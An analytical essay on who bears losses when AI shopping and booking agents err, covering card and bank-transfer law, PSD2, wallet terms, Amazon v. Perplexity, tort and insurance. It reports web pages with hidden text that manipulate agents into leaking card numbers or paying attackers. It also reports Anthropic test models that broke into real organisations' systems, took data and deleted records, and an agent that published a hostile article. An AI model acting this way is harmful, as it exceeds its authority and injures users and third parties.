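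Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use of a credit card is unauthorised only if someone other than the cardholder uses it without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder gets no benefit from it. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* has a similar test for bank payments, except that only actual authority counts, which seems better for the user. However, a payment doesn't count as unauthorised if it was made by someone to whom the user gave the card, code or other means of access.

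| | Credit card | Debit card or bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger pays without authority | User owes at most $50, and nothing for an online order made with just the card details | User owes up to $50 or $500, depending on how fast they report a lost card, and possibly more if they ignore a statement for 60 days |
| Someone the user gave access to goes too far | User owes everything until they notify the card issuer | User owes everything until they notify the bank |
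| The user has a valid claim against the seller | User can often raise it against the card issuer | No equivalent right in Regulation E |

The second row matters most for AI agents. The user owes nothing if a thief uses the card number to buy a $280 ticket online, but owes the $280 if a relative who has permission to buy a Friday ticket buys a Saturday one instead.

The commentary gives family members and coworkers as examples and doesn't mention software, so a user might argue that they never gave the card to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation. The user would still pay. If no other person made the payment, the natural conclusion is that the user made it with a program. If the provider made it, the user gave access to an organisation, which counts as a person under the definition.

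This extends rules that nobody wrote with AI agents in mind, and a court or the CFPB could reject the extension. The CFPB has less freedom over bank payments because the statute itself, as reproduced on Justia, contains the exclusion for people who were given access. Congress would probably have to change that exclusion.

Banks already tend towards the view that customers are responsible for an authorised agent's mistakes. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* (2026) reports that Bank of America, Capital One, ING and others warn consumers they may have to pay if an AI they authorised to buy things misunderstands them. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (2026), the security executive Aaron Painter also says banks treat an authorised agent's purchases as the customer's responsibility.

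Under both rules, liability depends heavily on whether the bank has been notified. Suppose the user has authorised a year of monthly flights and switches the agent off in the provider's app after the first mistake. If the agent pays again, the user may still be liable because the bank was never told that the agent's authority had ended, so it is safer to notify both the provider and the bank.

Kiplinger also reports Painter's suggestion to give the agent a separate checking account with a small balance. This caps the loss, but the user gives up the right in the last row of the table. PYMNTS reports that panelists at a November banking conference discussed the opposite danger, that a shopping task could expose more of a bank account than the purchase requires. A credit card with a low limit might be a better compromise.

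### Disputes with a seller who did nothing wrong

When a cardholder disputes a purchase, the bank can reverse the payment through the card network. This is called a *chargeback*, and the merchant usually bears the loss. The networks designed their dispute categories around problems such as fraud, duplicate charges, goods that never arrive and goods that don't match their description. If an agent buys a Saturday ticket by mistake and the airline described the ticket correctly, the purchase fits none of these categories.

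Regulation Z has the same gap. A cardholder who has first tried to settle with the merchant can raise most claims against the card issuer instead, and can withhold the disputed amount. The purchase must generally exceed $50 and have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home. State law decides where an online purchase took place. The claim also can't exceed what the cardholder still owes on that purchase. Under the CFPB commentary, this rule only preserves claims the cardholder already has against the merchant, and the user has no claim against an airline that delivered what it sold.

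A user who notices the mistake quickly may get all $280 back without showing whose mistake it was. US Department of Transportation rules (14 CFR 259.5) require airlines to either hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or allow free cancellation for 24 hours, if the customer books at least a week before departure. Travel sites that resell tickets may have different terms.

European consumers can return most things they buy online within 14 days without giving a reason. This would let them undo many of an agent's mistakes, such as buying a jacket in the wrong colour, although they may have to pay the return postage. But the right doesn't apply to flights, or to hotel rooms for specific dates, so European law protects buyers much better when an agent shops for clothes than when it books travel.

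### Europe's two models

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) has rules resembling each design, and the UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

The ask-first version is *strong customer authentication*, which Article 97 requires for most online payments that the payer initiates. The payer must prove their identity in two independent ways, such as a registered phone and a fingerprint. For an online purchase, the approval must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. If the user approves €280 to the airline, the agent can't use that approval to pay €400 or pay another company.

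However, the approval isn't tied to the date of the flight, so the user could confirm the right price and airline for the wrong day. The rule has exceptions, including some payments under €30 and payments to recipients the user has marked as trusted. A business can also collect later payments under an earlier authorisation if the user went through strong authentication when setting it up. These exceptions let an agent make some purchases without asking, but they don't make the provider responsible for the agent's mistakes.

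PSD2 generally requires the bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record that someone used the card isn't always enough. It is unclear how these rules apply when a customer deliberately gave an agent access and the agent misread the instructions. Sharing passwords or security codes with an agent could also count against the customer.

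The pay-back-later version is the direct debit, in which a business collects money from a customer's account under an authorisation that the customer gave earlier. Under Articles 76 and 77 of PSD2, a consumer can ask for a refund of a euro direct debit within eight weeks, without giving a reason:

1. The business collects €280 from the customer's account.
2. The customer asks their bank for a refund, and the bank has ten business days to pay.
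3. The bank recovers the money from the business's bank.
4. The business's bank recovers it from the business, and bears the loss if the business has no money left.

The last step gives banks a good reason to check which businesses they let collect direct debits. The customer doesn't have to trust the business, because two banks stand between them.

The refund returns the payment but doesn't cancel the contract. If a user reclaims a phone payment, the company can cut off the service. If the user reclaims an airfare, the airline can cancel the ticket or demand the money again, but it is in a worse position after the flight, whether the customer flew or left the seat empty. So an eight-week refund right for everything an agent buys would probably invite abuse and lead some merchants to refuse agents.

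The UK's Direct Debit Guarantee has no eight-week limit, but it covers only errors by the business or the bank. If an agent signs the user up to the wrong gym and the gym collects the agreed fee, neither the gym nor the bank has made a payment error.

The EU is replacing much of PSD2 with a new Payment Services Regulation. The European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in November 2025, but because of its long transition period, PSD2 still governs payments at the end of 2026. The European Commission originally proposed, in 2023, extending the direct debit refund right to card payments that a merchant initiates under an earlier authorisation. Even under such a rule, someone would have to decide whether the merchant or the user had initiated a purchase made by the user's agent.

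### What the wallet and the provider promise

OpenAI's wallet relies mostly on these existing protections. According to *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (Park, 2026), the merchant is the seller and handles refunds and cancellations, while the card issuer handles disputes, so OpenAI handles none of these. The wallet accepts credit cards but not debit cards, so users at least get the stronger set of US protections.

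The user's approval covers only what the screen shows, such as the merchant, items, total, card and delivery details. If anything important changes before payment, the wallet has to ask again. A user who approved a Friday flight and received a Saturday one could therefore show that the purchase went beyond the approval. That would be good evidence against OpenAI, but it is less clearly useful against the bank, because under Regulation Z the cardholder normally pays when someone they authorised exceeds that authority.

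If the screen showed a Saturday flight and the user approved it, the user has very little ground for complaint. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) gives a defective item as an example of an eligible dispute, and a flight on the wrong day isn't defective.

Providers' general terms also limit what users can recover. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms, like its business terms, capped the company's liability. The consumer cap was the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service over the previous twelve months. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, which is $40 less than the fare, and a new subscriber could recover at most $100.

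A liability cap limits how much a user can recover, but the user first needs a valid claim. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses to provide consumer services with reasonable care and skill, and they can't contract out of that duty. But an agent that gets 2% of bookings wrong might still meet that standard, especially if human travel agents make about as many mistakes. Nobody knows how courts will treat an error rate that the provider measured, disclosed and considered acceptable.

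### American Express's guarantee

American Express's planned protection goes further because it covers the case where the agent alone is at fault. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) quotes Luke Gebb, the company's head of innovation, who called this "a new paradigm in agentic commerce" and said it had not been figured out. He said American Express would back both the consumer and the merchant.

Unlike in a chargeback, the airline keeps the fare and American Express bears the loss. The published terms don't require the agent's provider to repay American Express, although a separate contract between them could. If American Express bears the loss, the provider has little financial reason to reduce the agent's error rate. But American Express decides which agents to register, and it could presumably drop one that caused too many claims.

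The agent sends American Express a statement of intent, which the company uses to judge claims. In an interview with This Week in Fintech, an American Express executive said that the company also stores the statement to help approve the purchase.

It isn't clear that American Express cardholders can claim for incorrect AI purchases yet. Kiplinger described American Express in November 2026 as the only credit card provider offering this protection. But in the terms it published in the spring, American Express said the protection would come "in the future", promised full terms later and reserved the right to change them. When the company extended the ChatGPT Wallet to more cardholders in December, Apetrei reported only that the card's usual protections would apply, subject to their terms.

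The guarantee may also add less to this wallet than it appears to. Suppose the user asks for a Friday flight, and the wallet shows a Saturday flight, which the user approves without reading closely. If American Express treats the original request as the user's intent, the agent made an error and the user gets $280. If it treats the final approval as the intent, the agent bought what the user wanted. The published terms refer to an "authenticated purchase intent" but don't specify which prevails when the request and the final approval differ. The guarantee would be much more valuable for an agent that buys without a final approval, such as one that buys at 3 a.m. under an instruction from the day before.

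### Who could most cheaply prevent the mistake

Wagman suggests deciding in advance who is liable, for example by assigning the loss to whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The card industry did something similar when it introduced chip cards. Whichever party hadn't adopted the technology bore certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave both banks and shops a reason to upgrade.

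If an agent books a flight for the wrong day after a clear instruction such as "Friday", the provider should probably pay. It can compare the requested and booked dates in software for every customer, whereas each user would have to check each booking. If the instruction was "next Friday", the user could have been more precise, but the provider could also have asked which date the user meant. If the airline's website displayed the wrong day, the airline should pay. A New York enforcement attorney on a panel that PYMNTS covered took the simpler view that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

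That default is attractive because the provider is also the only party that sees both the instruction and the purchase. It would need an exception for instructions that don't settle the question, and some protection against users who change their minds and blame the agent. Such protection is easier if the provider has kept a precise record of the request. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing the technical standards will agree on liability themselves, since each would prefer that someone else bear the loss.

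Banks and merchants can also protect themselves by refusing agents. JPMorgan, for example, blocks agents that use its customers' card numbers. According to PYMNTS, the payments company Stripe uses one-time virtual cards to get agents' purchases through, but merchants say these count as commercial cards and cost more to accept. Shoppers may therefore pay part of the cost of unclear liability through higher prices.

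### Fraud and manipulated agents

Users are in a stronger position when the merchant is dishonest. If a fake travel site charges a credit card for a ticket that doesn't exist, the user can dispute the charge because the site never delivered. If the site has vanished, its bank may have to cover the chargeback. In the UK, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 also makes the credit card company jointly liable for a seller's breach of contract or misrepresentation on most items priced above £100 and up to £30,000.

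Bank transfers are riskier. In the US, a transfer that the user's agent sends to a fraudster may well count as authorised. UK banks have had to reimburse many victims of payment scams since October 2024, up to £85,000 per claim. That rule assumes that the scammer deceived a person, but a customer whose agent fell for the scam while they were asleep has a good argument for the same treatment.

If a malicious web page manipulates the agent, who pays largely depends on what the page gets the agent to do. If hidden text makes the agent reveal the user's card number and the attacker then uses it to buy things, this is close to ordinary card theft, and the user should owe nothing. The ChatGPT Wallet reduces this risk because the agent never sees the real number. The card network issues a substitute number only after the user approves a purchase (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay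 without seeing your card number*).

Liability is harder to settle when hidden text makes the agent itself pay the attacker's shop. The commentary on Regulation Z treats a credit card transaction as unauthorised if someone obtained the card or "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. A user could argue that the attacker initiated the payment by manipulating the agent. The commentary on Regulation E refers only to someone who obtained the means of access from the consumer through fraud or robbery. The same attack could therefore cost a credit card user nothing and a debit card user $280.

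The table assumes that the user isn't insured and that the provider has made no special promise.

| Mistake | Who probably bears the loss | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong item within the limits: a $280 flight on Saturday | The user, minus anything the airline refunds; American Express, if its guarantee is in force and applies | Whether the provider owes the user anything for misreading a clear instruction |
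| Over the limit: a $400 flight when the user said $300 | The user, if the limit was only in the instruction; possibly the wallet or card company, if it promised to enforce the limit and didn't | Whether rules about a person who exceeds their authority apply to software |
| Fraud by a merchant: a ticket that doesn't exist | The merchant or its bank, for a credit card payment; often the user, for a US bank transfer | Whether rules for deceived customers protect a customer whose agent was deceived |
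| Agent manipulated by a web page | The merchant or a bank, if the attacker steals the card number and uses it; quite possibly the user, if the agent makes the payment itself | Whether the attacker or the user "initiated" a payment that the agent sent |

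## Harm to people who never dealt with the agent

Payment and refund rules divide the loss on a wrong flight among the people who took part in the purchase, which leaves out the friend whose passport details the agent sent to a dubious resale site. The user can consent to spending their own $280, but can't consent on the friend's behalf to sharing the passport number.

An ask-permission design doesn't help much because the agent asks the user rather than the person who could be harmed. A considerate user may say no on the friend's behalf, but few people look for dangers to others in a prompt about a fare. Under an act-and-compensate design, the friend has no account with the provider and no claim under its guarantee. In verifiable agent insurance, for example, only the user receives the signed hashes needed to make a claim.

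The friend may also never find out what happened. If someone uses the passport number for fraud a year later, nothing connects the fraud to a flight booking, let alone to a particular agent.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Sometimes the third party is a large company that notices the agent and can afford to sue. Perplexity, an AI startup, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through the user's account. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back.

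The users had agreed to this, but Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Amazon would not allow it. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) said the startup had once agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies settled on terms, but had then changed its position.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It wanted damages and an injunction (a court order to stop), according to Payments Dive. Amazon argued that Perplexity itself was entering Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant. It also objected that Perplexity had chosen not to send a signal that would have identified the Assistant as an agent and let Amazon block it.

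Perplexity replied that its servers never connected to Amazon's, and compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. It publicly defended customers' "right to hire labor". It also accused Amazon of caring more about showing people ads (Sriram and Nair, 2025).

The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, sided with Amazon in March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), her injunction barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data they had collected. She refused to make Amazon post a bond, which could have compensated Perplexity if the injunction turned out to be a mistake. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the injunction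 while it considered the case.

On August 4, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The hacking law applies to a person who enters a computer, and the opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), treats the Assistant as a tool. On the facts before the court, the customer was the person who used that tool to enter Amazon's computers. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

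Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case then returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, this time relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). That accusation could matter because Smith left open a different result if new facts showed that Perplexity controlled the Assistant more closely.

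### Whose consent counts

The court did not decide whether the user's permission is enough. If the customer is the one entering Amazon's computers, it doesn't matter under the hacking law whether Perplexity had permission to enter them. The opinion leaves Amazon free to set terms for its own customers, and it doesn't decide whether Perplexity could owe damages in tort (the law of compensation for wrongs outside contracts).

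The customer and Amazon seem to give separate consents. The customer can let an agent read their order history and spend their money, and Amazon can decide on what terms it deals with that customer. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison works fairly well for a company that sends thousands of agents, but less well for a customer who sends one assistant with a shopping list.

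The decision may also leave users in breach of contract. When Amazon started blocking Meta's Muse in September, it told shoppers that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". If the customer is the one entering the store, the customer may also be breaking those conditions. An airline could take the same position about the $300 flight, and the user would then be in breach of its terms even if the agent booked the right day.

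### Access for a price

Amazon wants the protection of a property rule. Under a liability rule, agents could enter without Amazon's permission, and their providers would pay an amount set by a court or regulator for any harm.

It is hard to decide what counts as harm. Suppose an agent's visit to Amazon saves the shopper $1 worth of time. The visit costs Amazon 10 cents in computing and customer service, and $2 in advertising revenue because the agent ignores the ads. The visit is worth making if the agent's provider owes Amazon 10 cents, but not if it owes $2.10. So before a court could set the price, it would have to decide whether Amazon has a right to its shoppers' attention. It probably doesn't, since a person who ignores every ad on the page owes Amazon nothing.

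The hacking law requires a $5,000 loss, and Chesney counted towards it the hours that Amazon's employees spent on tools to block agents. If agents had a right to enter if they paid, those hours would look more like the cost of keeping out paying visitors.

US copyright law has a rule of this kind. Once a song has been released, anyone can record a version without the songwriter's consent by paying a rate that a public board sets. A similar licence for shopping agents might charge a few cents per visit and require the agent to identify itself. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the AI AGENT Act would direct a federal agency to identify standards for how agents and platforms authenticate each other, but it wouldn't set a price.

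Hylton's test favors the property rule here because Amazon and Perplexity know each other and can negotiate. They may still never agree, since Amazon has its own AI agents and may not want a competitor in its store at any price. That would be a reason to regulate access on competition grounds, rather than because the owner is hard to find and ask.

### Organisations that didn't know they had been harmed

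In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic found the incidents by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar intrusion. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

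In the case Anthropic described in July as the most serious, a model took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that this model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another case, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

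Anthropic notified the three organisations on July 27, three days after identifying the incidents. At the time, it dated the earliest incident to April. It had reached two of the organisations by the time of the announcement, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic said it was working with those two on repairs and still trying to contact the third. By September it had notified everyone affected. The July announcement doesn't mention compensation.

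Nobody had asked these organisations for consent, and they had no policy to claim on. Anthropic was both provider and user, so a permission prompt would have gone to its own staff. The prompt might still have prevented the harm, because an employee who saw the name of a real company would probably have stopped the test. Anthropic also found that its auto-mode classifiers would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied in depth.

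Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, where a Claude model took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately connected it to the internet.

The victims learned of the harm because Anthropic looked for it and told them. Ordinary damages discourage companies from searching for harm and disclosing it. Suppose an intrusion does $100,000 of harm, and the victim has a one in four chance of tracing it without help. A company that stays silent expects to pay $25,000, while one that discloses the harm pays $100,000. Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning suggests charging $400,000 when the company stayed silent and the victim traced the harm anyway, which would remove the advantage of silence. The higher charge should also cover harm that a reasonable search would have found, or companies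 would stop searching.

### What tort law offers strangers

A stranger has no contract with the provider, so tort law is usually the only route to compensation. The most common claim is *negligence*, which requires the victim to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented, which is much the same calculation as deciding when an agent should ask permission. In the example of the leaked passport details, $7.20 of the saving from a prompt went to the friend, and negligence law can give the provider a reason to include that amount in its calculation.

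Victims of the Anthropic incidents would have an unusually strong negligence claim because Anthropic acknowledged that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Most victims would have to prove that themselves. They also have to show that the harm was foreseeable, which Yao considers a serious obstacle because neither the user nor the developer can predict the exact steps an agent will take. One answer is to require only that harm of that general kind was foreseeable. California has also passed a law, AB 316, that prevents defendants from avoiding liability merely by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

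Under *strict liability*, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Suppose a provider takes every reasonable precaution, and its agent still harms a stranger in one of every 10,000 bookings, by $400 each time. Over a million bookings, 100 strangers lose a total of $40,000. Negligence law leaves them with that loss because the provider was careful, whereas strict liability moves it to the provider, which could cover it by charging four cents more per booking. But the law applies strict liability only to certain categories, such as defective products and unusually dangerous activities, and it isn't settled whether AI agents fall into either of those.

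The EU's revised Product Liability Directive settles part of this question for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful. The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. These powers should help a stranger who has never seen the agent's logs.

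The directive covers only some kinds of harm, though. It compensates people, not companies, for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data that they didn't use for work. Negligence law has gaps too, because American courts generally don't compensate strangers for purely financial loss:

| Harm to a stranger | Negligence in the US | The EU's revised directive |
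|---|---|---|
| An agent leaks a friend's passport number | Uncertain, especially if nobody has misused it yet | No, though EU data protection law may provide a claim |
| An agent briefly holds the last seat, and another traveller pays $150 more elsewhere | Generally no | No |
| An agent deletes a company's records | Possibly, if the court treats the data as property | No |
| An agent deletes a person's family photos | Possibly, on the same condition | Yes, if a defect caused it |

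So the directive will probably do more for people injured by a household robot than for the typical victims of an agent that books travel or sends email. It wouldn't compensate the organisations in Anthropic's disclosures either. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### A defective product or a departure from instructions

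*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that tort law needs refinements rather than an overhaul. Judges already handle uncertain causation in medical malpractice, where a patient might have got worse even with good treatment, and Herbosch thinks they can treat AI similarly. He also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like a crack in a bottle that was there when it left the factory. This would help victims because manufacturers are strictly liable for such defects in the US, whereas victims claiming bad design usually have to show that a safer design was available.

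Herbosch considers how much choice the victim had. A driver chooses to use a self-driving car, but a hospital patient may not know that an AI is involved. People who never dealt with an agent are in the patient's position, and many have even less chance to find out about the AI.

Yao starts from the relationship between the user and the agent, and uses their interaction log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. If the user controlled every step, the agent was a tool, and ordinary product defect law applies. If the user set a goal and the agent chose the steps, courts can borrow from independent contractor law, which depends on who controlled how the work was done. If the agent went beyond what the user had authorised on its own, Yao draws on strict product liability and the rules on employees who abandon their work for a private errand.

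In the case of the friend's passport, the user asked for two tickets and the agent chose the resale site, so Yao's approach probably makes the provider responsible. It is harder to apply to the agent that published a hostile article about a programmer. The operator had given that agent broad freedom to fix bugs and write blog posts, and didn't review the article. One could argue that the operator authorised the article by allowing blog posts, or that nobody authorised an attack.

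Each proposal depends on evidence that the victim is unlikely to have. Yao's requires the log, and Herbosch's requires proof that the training data was inadequate. Even with full access to its own training records, Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause of its model's biased reasoning about whether the internet was real. The security company whose database that model entered would be unlikely to find the cause either.

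Yao's log would be more useful later. A court could let the stranger recover the full amount from either the user or the provider, as tort law sometimes allows when several people cause one harm. The user and the provider could then use the log to argue over their shares. Christina Lee, a law professor whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, argues that developers are "shadow principals" who influence an agent without fitting any existing category of agency law, and that courts therefore have no clear basis for imposing some of the duties that would protect third parties.

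### Compulsory insurance

A right to damages is worth little against a provider that can't pay, and when insurance is voluntary, many of the providers who most need it go without. Most countries faced the same problem with cars and made drivers buy liability insurance before taking a car on the road, so that an injured pedestrian can be compensated even if the driver can't pay. Many also have a fund, financed by insurers, for victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers.

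The law could require a provider to hold insurance before releasing an agent that can spend money, send messages or change other people's data. A fund could pay when nobody can tell whose agent did the harm. The fund is the best argument for the motor model, because neither a bond nor a voluntary policy helps a victim who can't name the provider. The victim would still have to show that an agent was responsible, which is much harder than showing that a car was.

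Agents would also need a traceable identifier, like a car's number plate. Amazon wanted the Assistant to identify itself, but Perplexity had an obvious reason to refuse, since Amazon could then block it. If only a registry could trace the identifier, and only after someone reported harm, victims could find the provider without every shop being able to use the identifier to block its agent.

The main objection to compulsory insurance is that it can let providers keep doing harm they could avoid. Suppose an agent leaks strangers' addresses, and each leak does $200 of harm, but courts award only $50 because they find the harm hard to value. Preventing each leak would cost $80, so the provider would rather let its insurer pay the $50. If its premium doesn't depend on its record, it won't even pay $10 to prevent a leak. Each victim, who never had a chance to refuse, is guaranteed $50 but still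 loses $150.

Motor insurance avoids some of this because drivers are subject to other rules too. The insurer pays a drunk driver's victim, but the state can still take away the driver's licence or imprison them. Compulsory insurance for agents would need similar support, such as the power to suspend an agent that keeps harming people, even if its insurer pays promptly.

The insurance would also need to come with a duty to tell victims. An insurer that pays only when someone claims saves money when nobody finds out, so it has the same reason as the provider to stay quiet. For the organisations in Anthropic's disclosures, this duty matters more than the insurance, because Anthropic can afford to compensate them but two of them didn't know there was anything to claim.

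Even then, liability insurance pays only what the insured party legally owes. The traveller who paid $150 more because an agent was holding the last seat would get nothing, because tort law gives them no claim.

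## Which actions can be paid for afterwards and which need consent first

Bonds, insurance and damages can cover the financial losses of people an agent harms, but that doesn't settle whether the agent should have asked them first. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick pictures each person's rights as a boundary around them and asks, more generally, whether others may cross it as long as they pay compensation.

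His standard is *full compensation*, which leaves the victim no worse off than if nobody had crossed the boundary. For the wrong flight, that means the $280 fare plus any other loss the mistake caused the user. He counts an action as forbidden only if the person who does it faces a penalty on top of compensation.

### Why not allow everything and pay

One reason Nozick gives for requiring consent first is that people fear some acts even when they know they will be compensated. Someone who hears that a man slipped, broke his arm and collected $2,000 might think the money more than made up for the injury. But if a stranger then said, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll pay you $2,000", the same person would spend the month afraid. Few people would be as afraid that someone might borrow their car and pay for it.

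Compensation doesn't address this fear because it goes only to the actual victims. If 1,000 people would each pay $20 to be rid of the worry, and one of them breaks an arm, a $2,000 payment covers the injury but leaves the other 999 people uncompensated for nearly $20,000 worth of worry.

A refundable flight is like the car, because few people would worry about an agent booking one by mistake. An agent that can read a user's medical records and send email is more like the stranger, because users may fear a leak even if the provider promises $10,000 for each one. However, Nozick is unsure how deep this argument goes. If people who grew up with such risks got used to them, fear would be a weaker reason for forbidding anything. People may get used to agents too, so the case for asking permission shouldn't rest on fear alone.

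Nozick's other main answer is that requiring consent lets the owner share in the gain from the exchange. Suppose Taney would sell his house for $300,000 and Marshall would pay up to $400,000. If Marshall can take the house and pay full compensation, he pays $300,000 and keeps the whole $100,000 gain. If he has to ask, Taney can hold out for a share. Nobody has a theory of the fair price, and Nozick thinks the best way to find out what two people would agree on is to let them negotiate.

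Refunding the user's loss may not be enough when the provider profits from the agent's action. If an agent picks a hotel that costs $40 more than the one the user wanted, and the hotel pays the provider a $60 commission, the provider can refund the $40, leave the user no worse off, and still make $20. The provider then has an incentive to let the agent do it again. An honest mistake, such as booking a flight on the wrong day, hardly raises this problem because nobody gains from it. A provider that profits from a purchase should therefore get consent first, or at least give up the profit when the user objects.

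### Why not forbid everything without consent

If every boundary crossing without consent were punishable, people would risk punishment for accidents. Sometimes nobody knows in advance who the victim will be, or the victim can't be reached, like the man in one of Nozick's examples who is halfway through six months in a monastery under a vow of silence. Nozick concludes that acting first and compensating later is acceptable only if getting consent beforehand was impossible or very costly. He doesn't think this condition is enough, because an action can be hard to get consent for and still be too frightening or too pointless to allow. He admits that he hasn't found a precise principle.

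An act-and-compensate design can't justify a single purchase by claiming that the agent had no way to get consent, because the agent can usually message the user. A better argument for the design is that users who get too many questions stop reading the questions. With strangers, the agent often does have no way to get consent, because it can't find them to ask, but they haven't agreed to any terms either.

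### Getting the thing back or getting something else

Some losses are hard to compensate even when the victim is happy with the amount. *Theories of compensation* (Goodin, 2010) explains this by distinguishing two kinds of compensation. *Means-replacing* compensation gives people another way to pursue the same ends, as an artificial leg does for someone who has lost a leg. *Ends-displacing* compensation gives them a different satisfaction instead. Goodin's example is a Mediterranean cruise for a bereaved person.

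Whether a wrong flight can be paid for afterwards depends on the purpose of the trip, even when the agent's mistake and the ticket price are the same. If the user was going on a beach holiday, $280 buys another ticket and the holiday starts a little late. If they were going to their sister's wedding, no payment will get them there. The provider could pay another $5,000, and the user might even decide that they had come out ahead, but they would still have missed the wedding.

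Ends-displacing compensation pushes people into a life they didn't choose, even if it is an equally good one. An economist might object that someone who is just as well off has nothing to complain about. Goodin answers with the example of someone who sells a house without the owner's permission, then points out that he got an exceptionally good price and that the owner would have agreed if he could have reached them. That may be true, but the owner still didn't agree to the sale.

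Money works as a replacement when the victim can buy another of the same thing. Whether the thing is for sale matters more than its price. Goodin tells of a church that lost a Constable painting worth £100,000 and had insured it for only £2,000. The vicar explained that insuring it for more was pointless because they could never have replaced it. Providers therefore shouldn't assume that low demand for insurance means users don't care. A user may refuse to pay $10 to insure their family photos because the payout wouldn't bring the photos back.

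Goodin would still pay people for irreplaceable losses, as the best anyone can do, but he denies that the payment makes it right to inflict the loss. *The Irreplaceability of Place* (2021) argues that both kinds of compensation fail islanders who lose their homeland, and that the ends-displacing kind can add to the harm. Someone whose diagnosis was leaked by an agent might likewise take an automatic $50 credit as an insult.

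The wrong itself also matters, separately from the loss. Hayenhjelm reports in *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos* that, on the dominant view, compensation can't fully repair a moral wrong without punishment or an apology. This adds to the case for charging a provider more than a refund when it breaks a promise to ask.

### Recourse's three classes

Engineers have drawn similar lines for practical reasons. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, which describes the system that backs an agent's actions with a bond, sorts those actions by what anyone can do when they go wrong:

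| Class | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing a file that has a version history | Software restores the old version |
| Compensable | Deleting too many database rows when a snapshot exists | Software repairs what it can, and the bond pays for the rest |
| Excluded | Leaks, irreversible transfers, physical effects | A person has to approve the action first |

The line between the last two classes depends on evidence. An action is compensable if the parties can limit the possible harm in advance and measure it afterwards. Goodin instead draws the line by whether money can replace the loss, though the two tests often give the same answer. A leaked diagnosis fails both tests because nobody can say where the information will end up and no payment can make people forget it.

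Recourse and Goodin can also disagree. If the deleted rows held a family's messages from a father who has died, a contract could still count them and pay $2 for each. Recourse would treat the loss as settled, but Goodin wouldn't. Conversely, Recourse is cautious about physical effects, even though paying for a scratched car is an ordinary form of compensation. This caution is reasonable because its system has to compute payouts from signed records, and a physical accident may not leave any. But the problem is the available evidence more than whether money can compensate for the damage.

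*Revisable by Design* (2026) has a similar scheme, with a separate class for actions that change nothing. It counts an action as irreversible if compensation is impossible or would cost too much. Under this definition, an airline can make a ticket purchase irreversible by raising the cancellation fee.

"Reversible" is also a stricter standard than it sounds. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring something exactly:

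1. Someone recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The person or company the agent works for can put it back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version.

Deleting PocketOS's database failed the second requirement because only the hosting company could restore it. It also failed the third if any rental customer arrived while the bookings were missing.

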